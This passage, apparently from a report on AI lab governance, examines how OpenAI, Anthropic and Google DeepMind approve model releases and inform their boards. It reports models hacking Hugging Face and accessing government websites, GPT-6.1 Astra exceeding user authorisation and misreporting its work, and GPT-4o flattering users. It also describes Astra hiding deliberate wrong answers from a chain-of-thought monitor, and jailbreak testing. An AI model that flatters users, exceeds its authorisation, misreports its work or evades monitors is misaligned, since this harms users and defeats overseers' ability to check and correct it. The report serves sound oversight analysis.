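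A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. He admitted that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. He had foreseen the problem and in April agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The company also held back some multimedia features, including the new voice function. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* said the voice function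 would arrive in the autumn.

The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI would still have had something to launch if the newest version failed. But the plan only worked if someone recognised an alarming result in time. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was supposed to examine the results, but staff had warned it that its time would be limited, and it had no power to insist on another week.

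In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had based their first results for GPT-4o on incomplete data. An analysis finished after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's system card for the model, published that August, rated it low in three risk categories and just inside medium for persuasion. The framework allowed the release of a medium-risk model, so if the Journal's sources meant that rating, a slower review would probably have reached the same decision. A slower review might still have led OpenAI to fix the problem before the public had the model. The card came out almost three months after the launch, too late to help a director or anyone else question the release.

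None of these accounts covers what the board heard. Under the rules at the time, the SAG's chair was supposed to share the group's assessment with the directors. If the chair did, the directors may have learned that GPT-4o had passed without learning how little time the SAG had to check it. The board didn't create the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) until later that month, so the committee couldn't have helped.

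Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for future releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Held promised more time for testing in future. In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Madry had run the tests that the SAG relied on, and the move came within a year of the team's creation. OpenAI said he would still work on safety.

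### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

By OpenAI's account, some expert testers noticed before the update launched that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of these results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

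The trial with users was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. A favourable result could not rule out the fault that the testers had partly noticed. The scores alone would also have given a director no reason to object. The director would have needed to hear that experienced testers were uneasy.

OpenAI didn't name who overruled the testers or say whether it had told the SSC. The SAG probably had no formal part in the decision, because flattery is not one of the severe harms the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. This change meant staff could hold up a release over a problem the framework didn't cover.

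### Safety teams move under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams and part of its research organisation under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called this the second such merger in less than two years.

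Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also acknowledged, in a passage of the memo that WIRED published, that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". The GPT-4o launch supports his argument to some extent, because safety staff who work alongside researchers are less likely to receive a finished model only a week before launch.

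Critics of the merger argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Heidecke's job had included the tests for dangerous capabilities, so the merger affects the evidence that reaches the SAG, even if the group's membership stays the same. A tester who wants to report bad news about a model may now have to convince a manager who is also responsible for finishing it. The best protection would be a second way to get such news to the directors, which the current framework doesn't guarantee.

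### The pauses of summer 2026

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some training of its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for how a model must behave. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it held back some larger training runs for longer, restarted the biggest on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

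Meanwhile, Astra too had produced worrying test results. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. The next day it announced a second restriction, a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also promised constant monitoring of Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, acting on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news.

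These pauses slowed OpenAI in a competitive market, and they are decent evidence that safety findings can change what its managers do. How the decisions relate to the written rules is less clear. The SAG is supposed to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI wrote only that "we" had reached these conclusions. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after the first warning.

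That gap matters because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development after a Critical rating. While the rating was undecided, this requirement arguably didn't apply, and OpenAI continued the work that met its new controls. This may have been sensible, since the first results were only days old and the company had tightened security immediately. But a director would have wanted to know when the SAG first discussed the rating, and whether any of its members thought all development should stop.

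The restart on 28 August raises a similar question, because OpenAI wrote that it had put new safety and security requirements in place but didn't say who checked that the training run met them. Managers who have announced a pause are under growing pressure to end it, so this was a good time for someone outside management to look at the evidence, and the SSC had the authority to do so. OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September don't mention the SAG, the SSC or the board.

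### The release of Astra

There is written evidence that the SAG took part in the review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This matches the written procedure.

The SAG most likely agreed that the safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI's sentence can also mean that the leadership alone reached that conclusion, after hearing a recommendation whose content OpenAI didn't disclose. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing one line with the SAG's recommendation, its date and any conditions.

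The reviewers had test results from OpenAI's own experts and from Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser without any hints. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a version lacking some protections, and it took another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's results were somewhat less alarming than OpenAI's because it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

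The case for release depended on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies looked for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's protections, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches, however, found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks. The company added protections against these and was still testing them when it published the card.

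Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first. The SAG can recommend this kind of condition, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the SAG asked for it or managers had already planned it.

Astra's ability to control its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, should have interested the directors more than any hacking score. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading this reasoning, and Astra was much better at controlling it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told both models to deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if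 Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and in most other tests it behaved better than its predecessor. But the SAG's judgement depends on capability tests, which are less trustworthy if a model can deliberately fail them without being detected. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, and said that limited testing time had made its analysis less deep. Some testers had also been short of time with GPT-4o two years earlier.

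OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published at the launch, lists the decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the release. But on 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain the limits of its tests of Astra's behaviour, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A director who approved of the launch based on the original card would have read a less cautious version.

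It isn't publicly known what the SSC was told about Astra, or when. Astra was the first model rated Critical, so it must count as a "major" release, and OpenAI's 2024 promise of a briefing should have applied. If OpenAI kept the promise, the SSC heard about Astra's results and could have halted the launch. The launch summary, like the two earlier posts, doesn't mention the committee or the board. Committees of directors seldom announce their meetings, so the lack of a public statement is only weak evidence that nobody briefed the SSC.

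On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, while its own testers were still carrying out a new wave of attacks. If the SSC was first briefed on the evidence after that announcement, it could halt the launch only by publicly contradicting the company's managers.

Managers handled the public defense of the release. Brockman told reporters that "safety has to become our top priority" at this level of capability, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Altman answered questions about Astra's safety on television, as Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported. Altman also sits on the board, but he was speaking as chief executive.

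### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, to the public. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for accurately reporting its work to them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but was worse, or at least not good enough, at staying within limits.

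This is the strongest example of OpenAI's review stopping a product. It also seems to follow the policy OpenAI promised after the flattering update, since the company held back a model because of how it behaved, not because it had crossed a new threshold for hacking or biology. But OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had accessed information on the websites of two US government agencies, and politicians from both parties were calling for limits on AI. A release that went wrong that week would have been very damaging, so the decision doesn't show how managers would treat a similar result in a quieter month.

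Jain was the only person CBS News quoted on OpenAI's behalf. The public statements fit several accounts of the delay. The SAG may have recommended against release and the leadership may have agreed, or the safety systems team may have found the fault early, in which case the model might never have reached the SAG. The SSC may have asked for the delay or learned of it from news reports.

The difference matters for judging the rules, because the hard case is when the panel objects and the chief executive wants to go ahead. Neither Astra nor GPT-6.1 Astra is known to have been such a case. Managers held back on their own, which is good, but outsiders can't tell from that whether the SAG or the SSC could have made them do so.

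A withheld model also has less of a public record, because OpenAI may never publish a system card for it. OpenAI did publish an addendum to the Astra card on 26 October to cover GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. But the directors are among the few people who could demand GPT-6.1 Astra's test results and check whether the company's explanation was complete.

### The letter to the committee

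On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI let examine the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

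*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a rare description of contact between safety staff and directors. Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He did this "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", the three wrote, and understood that senior people supported it. The three didn't name the directors or say how often he spoke to them.

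If that is right, some directors had a source of information about safety other than the chief executive's briefings. The board lacked one in 2022, when Tasha McCauley learned of the India test only by chance. But Balesni's contact was about an agreement between companies, and the letter doesn't say that he discussed the SAG's findings on Astra or any other release.

The three also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo". They wrote that OpenAI had never raised the allegation with them, so they couldn't answer what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They didn't explain who had written the memo, what it was about, or who had allegedly shared it with whom. It could have been a paper for the directors that somebody passed to outsiders, but the letter is too vague to confirm that. Nor is the letter evidence that the board did or didn't receive a particular warning.

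OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement. The company was not more specific, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

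The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak said managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him calling the dismissals "pretextual".

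Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking details to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

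None of these statements was made under oath, and either side could be leaving something out. A company can have good reasons not to publish the details of an employee's misconduct, and the Hugging Face investigation involved sensitive material. But because OpenAI won't give details, its accusation is impossible to check. The researchers have explained each incident they know about, while OpenAI says there is more. The two sides barely disagree on the technical point. OpenAI's own tests had shown that Astra was harder to monitor, and its research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment.

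The three researchers wrote to the SSC and the SAG because both oversee safety, and the dismissals could affect what staff tell them. Employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed may stop telling outsiders about problems and may hesitate to tell directors too. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They didn't ask for a similar rule about talking to directors, although one would help the SSC a great deal.

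The reply of 9 October came from OpenAI's research leaders, not from the SSC. The research organisation has also run the safety teams since the July merger, so managers from the part of the company that had employed the three answered a complaint addressed to its overseers. The SSC may have looked into the dismissals privately. If it relied on the company's internal investigation, it would have needed to see the evidence itself, including the notes of what managers told Korbak and Balesni when dismissing them.

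## Who approves a release at Anthropic, and what do its board and trustees see?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The RSO is an employee who runs the company's written policy on catastrophic risks. The policy doesn't provide for a safety panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with power to elect directors, usually hear about the decision afterward.

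These rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It refines version 3.0, February's complete rewrite of the policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is voluntary and covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate documents.

### Who approves a Risk Report

The main document in Anthropic's process is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models, plus any model used internally that poses much greater risks than those in the last report. In it, Anthropic has to explain what the models can do, how it protects against misuse, how much risk remains, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

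The company's "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually ask trusted outsiders too. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) "for final review and approval". These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

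The RSO's duties also include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". On paper, this gives the RSO more authority than OpenAI's panel, which can only make recommendations. But Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the RSO. A chief executive with that power could dismiss an RSO who refuses to approve a release. The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the same person interprets the rules and applies them.

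After approving a report, the chief executive and the RSO must "promptly share" their decision with the board and the Trust, along with the report and the internal feedback. The feedback is the most useful part for a director. Anthropic's directors should be able to read staff objections in writing, though not necessarily before the decision. OpenAI's directors have no automatic right to see what their company's safety staff thought of a release.

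The board and the Trust have more power over some other matters. Anthropic can go ahead against the advice of a body it must "consult", but not without a body's "approval" where that is required. The table quotes Anthropic's wording for each case (LTBT means the Trust).

| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | Managers "promptly share" it after they approve it | Managers "promptly share" it after they approve it |
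| A Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals | "Explicit approval" | "Explicit approval" |
| Changes to the RSP | "Approved by the Board" | "In consultation with the LTBT" |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic will "consult with the Board" | Anthropic will "obtain the approval of the LTBT" |
| Plans and developments related to Risk Reports | No regular briefing promised | Anthropic will "regularly brief the LTBT" |
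| Staff reports of possible breaches | "Quarterly updates" | No updates promised |

The Trust gained several of these rights only recently. Anthropic announced that version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, formalised the Trust's briefings and let it approve outside reviewers. That version also let the Trust ask for an outside review of any Risk Report. The RSP doesn't give the board this right, although directors could presumably insist on a review.

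### A release between two reports

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a release can fall between two reports. Suppose the company publishes one on 1 September and releases an imaginary model, Heron, on 6 October. The next report might not appear until 1 March.

If Anthropic decides that Heron is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of Heron when it releases the model. The rule about sharing decisions and internal feedback with the board and the Trust applies to Risk Reports but not to these shorter analyses. A director might therefore read the analysis at the same time as everyone else, without seeing the objections staff had raised.

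If Anthropic decides that Heron isn't significantly more capable, the RSP doesn't require any new document for the board. Adding Heron's code feature later wouldn't clearly require one either. The trustees might hear about such a release in a briefing, but the board would depend on arrangements outside the RSP to learn of it.

Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are directors and will normally know about a release. The board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October 2026. Its two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They could ask for a briefing before every release, but the RSP doesn't mention their committee or entitle it to one.

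### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement about Claude Opus 4.6 partly shows how the company judges a model. Under the older version of the RSP then in force, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, the company would have to identify the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

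Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

This is a fairly candid account of a close call, and publishing the sabotage report was a sensible precaution. But in the announcement Anthropic referred only to "our determination", without saying who had made it, whether any staff disagreed, or what the directors had seen. Directors would most want to hear from dissenting staff when a decision rests on subjective judgement.

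Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after version 3.4 had taken effect. The company had to give the public a separate analysis only if the model was significantly more capable than Anthropic's own earlier ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi called Opus 5.5 "clearly" the best model available at the time, but that was a comparison with rival models, so it doesn't settle whether the analysis was required.

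Under version 3.4, the RSO had to approve the release if it counted as a "relevant" deployment decision, as the release of a new flagship model surely did. The RSP requires Anthropic to publish its own conclusions, but not the date of that approval, the internal feedback, or the date the board and the Trust learned of the decision. Anthropic may choose to disclose these in a system card. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether a director could have objected to Opus 5.5 before its release or only afterwards.

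### What dropping the pledge to pause changed

Under the first RSP, published in September 2023, the board approved capability tests in advance. Anthropic ended this in October 2024, with version 2.0, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal criticism of those reports, and widened the RSO's duties.

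In the early versions, Anthropic also promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place first, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research on the newest models.

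Under the old pledge, the chief executive and the RSO had to judge whether the protections were adequate, and if they weren't, the policy required them to stop. They now have to judge whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risk. They can approve a release while admitting that the risk is high in absolute terms, as long as Anthropic says so in its Risk Report and explains its reasoning.

Directors can also no longer just ask whether the company has the required protections and object if it doesn't. They have to argue with managers about drawbacks, benefits and other companies' plans, and the managers know far more about all three.

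Anthropic partly makes up for this with the rule on comparisons with rivals. Managers might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors offer something similar. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether the role was major, but it is probably the RSO, who interprets the policy. Managers who wanted to avoid a vote could stress the model's benefits instead.

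Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up in AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has "strong evidence" that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

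These conditions will be hard to meet, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. Since April 2026 the RSP has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. Managers may therefore pause out of caution, but this statement doesn't give directors a rule they can hold managers to.

### Disagreement, outside review and reports of breaches

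Employees are unusually well placed to tell whether a Risk Report is accurate. Anthropic shares the full version with at least 200 of them, out of a workforce that thezvi puts at about 5,300. Other staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few cuts. Until July 2026 all of them were supposed to get the full report. Anthropic narrowed access because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing quickly. That is reasonable, but it means fewer people can notice if something is missing from the report.

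Outsiders see less. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that too much is missing, so managers can't avoid a review by disagreeing with the trustees about the cuts. For models below that threshold, the Trust can still ask for a public or private review.

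A report's reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved in the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers are meant to be free to criticise both the report and Anthropic's conduct.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. If the directors have to approve a report, they may therefore vote before the reviewers have answered. Anthropic says it will try to get outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

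Staff can also report a possible breach of the RSP, anonymously or by name. They can go to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic has to investigate each report, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation.

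The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including the ones Anthropic couldn't substantiate, so managers can't hide a complaint from the directors by deciding it has no merit. If a complaint proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. In other cases, directors might not learn of a complaint for up to three months, and Anthropic could have released the model by then.

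A complaint about the RSO must go to at least one board member. Anthropic has no similar rule for complaints about its chief executive, Dario Amodei, although he shares the final decision on releases. An employee who believed Amodei had approved a release improperly could report it to the RSO or to another executive, both of whom may work for him. The board would still hear about it in the next quarterly update, but a direct route to the board would be safer.

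Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Any such agreement must also leave them free to reveal that it exists, unlike the one that the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton signed.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. In 2024 the company reviewed its own first year under the policy and disclosed several small failures. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these failures posed minimal risk. Publishing them is a good sign, though failures like these are easy for a company to admit.

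### How the Trust gets its power

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit company now is. Anthropic didn't think this legal form was enough, because it doesn't make directors answerable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees, meant to hold directors accountable to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

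The Trust holds a single "Class T" share, which gives it the right to elect some of the directors. It can't run the company or dismiss its staff. In December 2023, when the Trust elected one of five directors, a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President". If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had elected.

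Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted that the threat became more serious in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by 7 October one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty. The vacancy ended that majority, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

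Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its new structure gives the founders more power. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Trust elects three directors on its own, and shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the founders are expected to control that committee. Daniela Amodei is one of its members.

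Anthropic can fairly say that the Trust elects most of the board, but that majority depends on a director the founders are willing to accept. In a dispute over a risky release, the Trust could count on choosing only three of the seven directors.

It is also unclear how well the trustees can judge a Risk Report. thezvi sees the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Kahn (2026) reported in October on its newest member, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. A scientist from another field may be very good at spotting weak evidence, but trustees who aren't specialists will depend on Anthropic's briefings, much as OpenAI's directors depended on their company's in 2022. This is a good reason for them to use their right to request an outside review.

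### How much of the Trust's terms is public

The agreement that governs the Trust was not public in early October 2026, loops wrote, and the Trust didn't have to file public documents about itself. Anthropic's corporate charter didn't let shareholders override the Trust, so loops presumed that the agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. The terms matter because trustees who know that shareholders can remove their powers may be reluctant to use them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished in Switzerland by Bilanz, also called the Trust opaque.

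Anthropic answered part of this criticism in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which explains the share classes and how each director gets a seat. thezvi concluded from it that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. So the people best placed to override the trustees are the managers whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check, together with their staff.

Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plan. In the prospectus, it said its provisions for a future without the Trust's special share would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This argument has some merit, since a badly designed trust with unlimited power could do lasting damage. But it would be easier to accept if outsiders could see exactly when the founders may use that flexibility and whether they must give reasons.

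### Has anyone disputed what Anthropic's board was told?

Critics such as loops and thezvi object to who holds power at Anthropic, but they don't describe a case in which managers gave the directors false information about a safety review. No dispute at Anthropic like the one over OpenAI's GPT-4 features is well documented.

The lack of a publicly known misstatement to Anthropic's board is weak evidence that its directors have always been well informed. The public learned about OpenAI's dispute through the leaks, interviews and testimony that followed Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's board hasn't had a comparable public break with its chief executive, so a similar misstatement there could easily have stayed private.

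A dispute concerning a Risk Report should be easier to settle than OpenAI's, because the directors and trustees would each have the report, the decision and the internal feedback, and could compare them with what managers had told them. For a model released between reports, they might have only the published analysis and their own notes of a briefing.

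## Who approves a release at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

At Google, a safety panel called the Launch Review forum approves new models. Meta attributes the decision to "senior decision-makers", Microsoft leaves it to the executives in charge of AI governance, and xAI hasn't made clear who decides. None of the four appears to have promised to show its directors a safety panel's findings on each release.

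### Google DeepMind's forum and councils

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, "approves model releases". That would give it more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But Google's description of the forum doesn't name its members or explain whether a senior executive can overrule them. If most of them manage the teams that built the model, the forum is a weaker check than its power to approve releases suggests.

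Google DeepMind also has two review councils. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. That council checks research and projects against Google's AI Principles, a general statement of how the company develops AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from future systems. The Responsibility and Safety Council's role is "advising and partnering with" other teams, so it probably can't block a release, but the forum would find it hard to ignore an objection from the chief operating officer.

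Google reviews the products it builds on a model separately, through other forums and expert reviews. When it let Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser, it required a human to confirm sensitive steps, such as making a payment or posting on social media. The panel reviewing Heron, the imaginary model, wanted much the same condition for Heron's code feature. A director who hears that the Launch Review forum approved a Gemini model doesn't know from that alone whether the Chrome feature passed its own review, or on what conditions.

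### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's written policy on severe risks, sets two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when, without protections, it could contribute to severe harm, for example by giving attackers substantial help with major cyberattacks. Tracked Capability Levels, which Google added in April 2026, are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe.

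Before the first release of a frontier model, staff test whether it has reached any of these levels. If it hasn't, the company treats the risk as acceptable. If it has, staff add protections and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case. The company can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

This function is probably the Launch Review forum, but the framework doesn't identify it. The governance section is one short paragraph, in which Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a personal assessment by a member of the research group GovAI, objects that Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The assessment still calls the new version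 an improvement, partly because the tracked levels trigger a review earlier.

Google's wording about who decides was slightly firmer a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) promised that a "corporate governance body" would review the safety case and that a model would become generally available only if that body approved it. The current rule also covers more limited releases. For low-risk ones, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, staff may skip the full capability assessment. This exception is reasonable because the governance function must accept the risk beforehand.

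Google requires a new assessment of a later version of a model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and staff believe the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's panel decides ambiguous cases, but Google doesn't specify who does. A team that wants to launch quickly has an incentive to call the improvement minor.

Google may also favour releasing a model if rivals already offer a similarly capable one with weaker protections. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework doesn't require directors to approve a decision that relies heavily on this comparison.

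### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that the missing card appeared to break such promises. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had carried out "assurance evaluations" and other tests before the release, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google then published the card in April.

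The complaint was about publication, so it doesn't show that Google skipped its internal review. The Launch Review forum may have had all the results in March. But until the card appeared, outsiders had to rely on the company's assurances, as did any director who hadn't asked for the results. Google handled the November 2025 launch of Gemini 3 better, publishing a report that explained how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to release.

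### What reaches Alphabet's board

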